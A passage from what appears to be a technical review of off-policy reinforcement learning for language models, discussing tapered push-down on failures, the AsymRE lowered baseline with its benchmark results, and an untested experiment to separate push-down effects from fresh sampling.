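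A taper of this kind reduces the push on a failure as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, which fresh sampling does automatically. Huo and colleagues point out that Le Roux and colleagues use a similar taper, which multiplies the push on a failure by $\min\{1,\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)\}$, where $\mu$ is the policy that generated it. Without the cap at 1, this factor would be the exact off-policy correction from the discussion of the baseline identity, and old failures would have the same average effect as fresh ones. Reweighting old failures can't supply mistakes that the old policy never made, or any new successes.

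### Lowering the baseline

A simple way to weaken push-down is to lower the baseline. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal et al., 2025) subtracts a constant $\kappa$ from the group's average reward $\bar R$, so its method, AsymRE, weights each response by $R-\bar R+\kappa$. With a success rate of 25% and $\kappa=0.1$, a success gets a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.75, and a failure gets $-0.15$ instead of $-0.25$.

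This is the lowered baseline that Cao and colleagues analysed. Their intuition is that failures from a different policy are not very useful to learn from. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise treats the shift as added imitation of an older version of the model. The imitation applies equally to good and bad responses, so if every response to a prompt fails, AsymRE makes them all slightly more likely.

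AsymRE showed a modest gain over GRPO in an outside test. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the two on seven mathematics benchmarks in one off-policy setting, where the average single-attempt score was 48.4% for AsymRE and 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE did better on four of the benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), and worse on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions, including AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%). In the Countdown experiment, AsymRE solved 14.4% of puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 15.7% for DRPO.

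Advantages that sum to zero may still contribute unequally to the loss. *ASymPO* (2026) studies asynchronous training, in which the model trains on responses from older versions of itself. Each response contributes its advantage times its average negative log-probability per token to the loss. If a success and a failure have advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ but averages of 0.5 and 1.5, the failure's contribution is three times as large in magnitude. The paper links this imbalance to unstable training.

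### Limiting harm and causing gains

Gate-DPO, DRPO and AsymRE all improve on methods that push down too hard on data the current policy didn't generate. Their gains are evidence that uncontrolled push-down hurts training on offline or stale data, but not that push-down produces the gains of on-policy training. They fit better with Tang and colleagues' suggestion that part of the gap between online and offline training comes from contrastive losses performing poorly on fixed data.

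A direct test would train with and without a taper on both fixed and fresh responses, using the same labels throughout. If fresh sampling helps mainly by limiting the push-down on unlikely text, the taper should help a great deal offline and hardly at all online, and tapered offline training should come close to the online result. If the new responses themselves help, online training should still do better however well the taper works. None of these papers includes that experiment. Their language-model comparisons of gates, tapers and shifted baselines use fixed or stale responses, and Wang and colleagues varied push-down in on-policy training without a matching offline arm.
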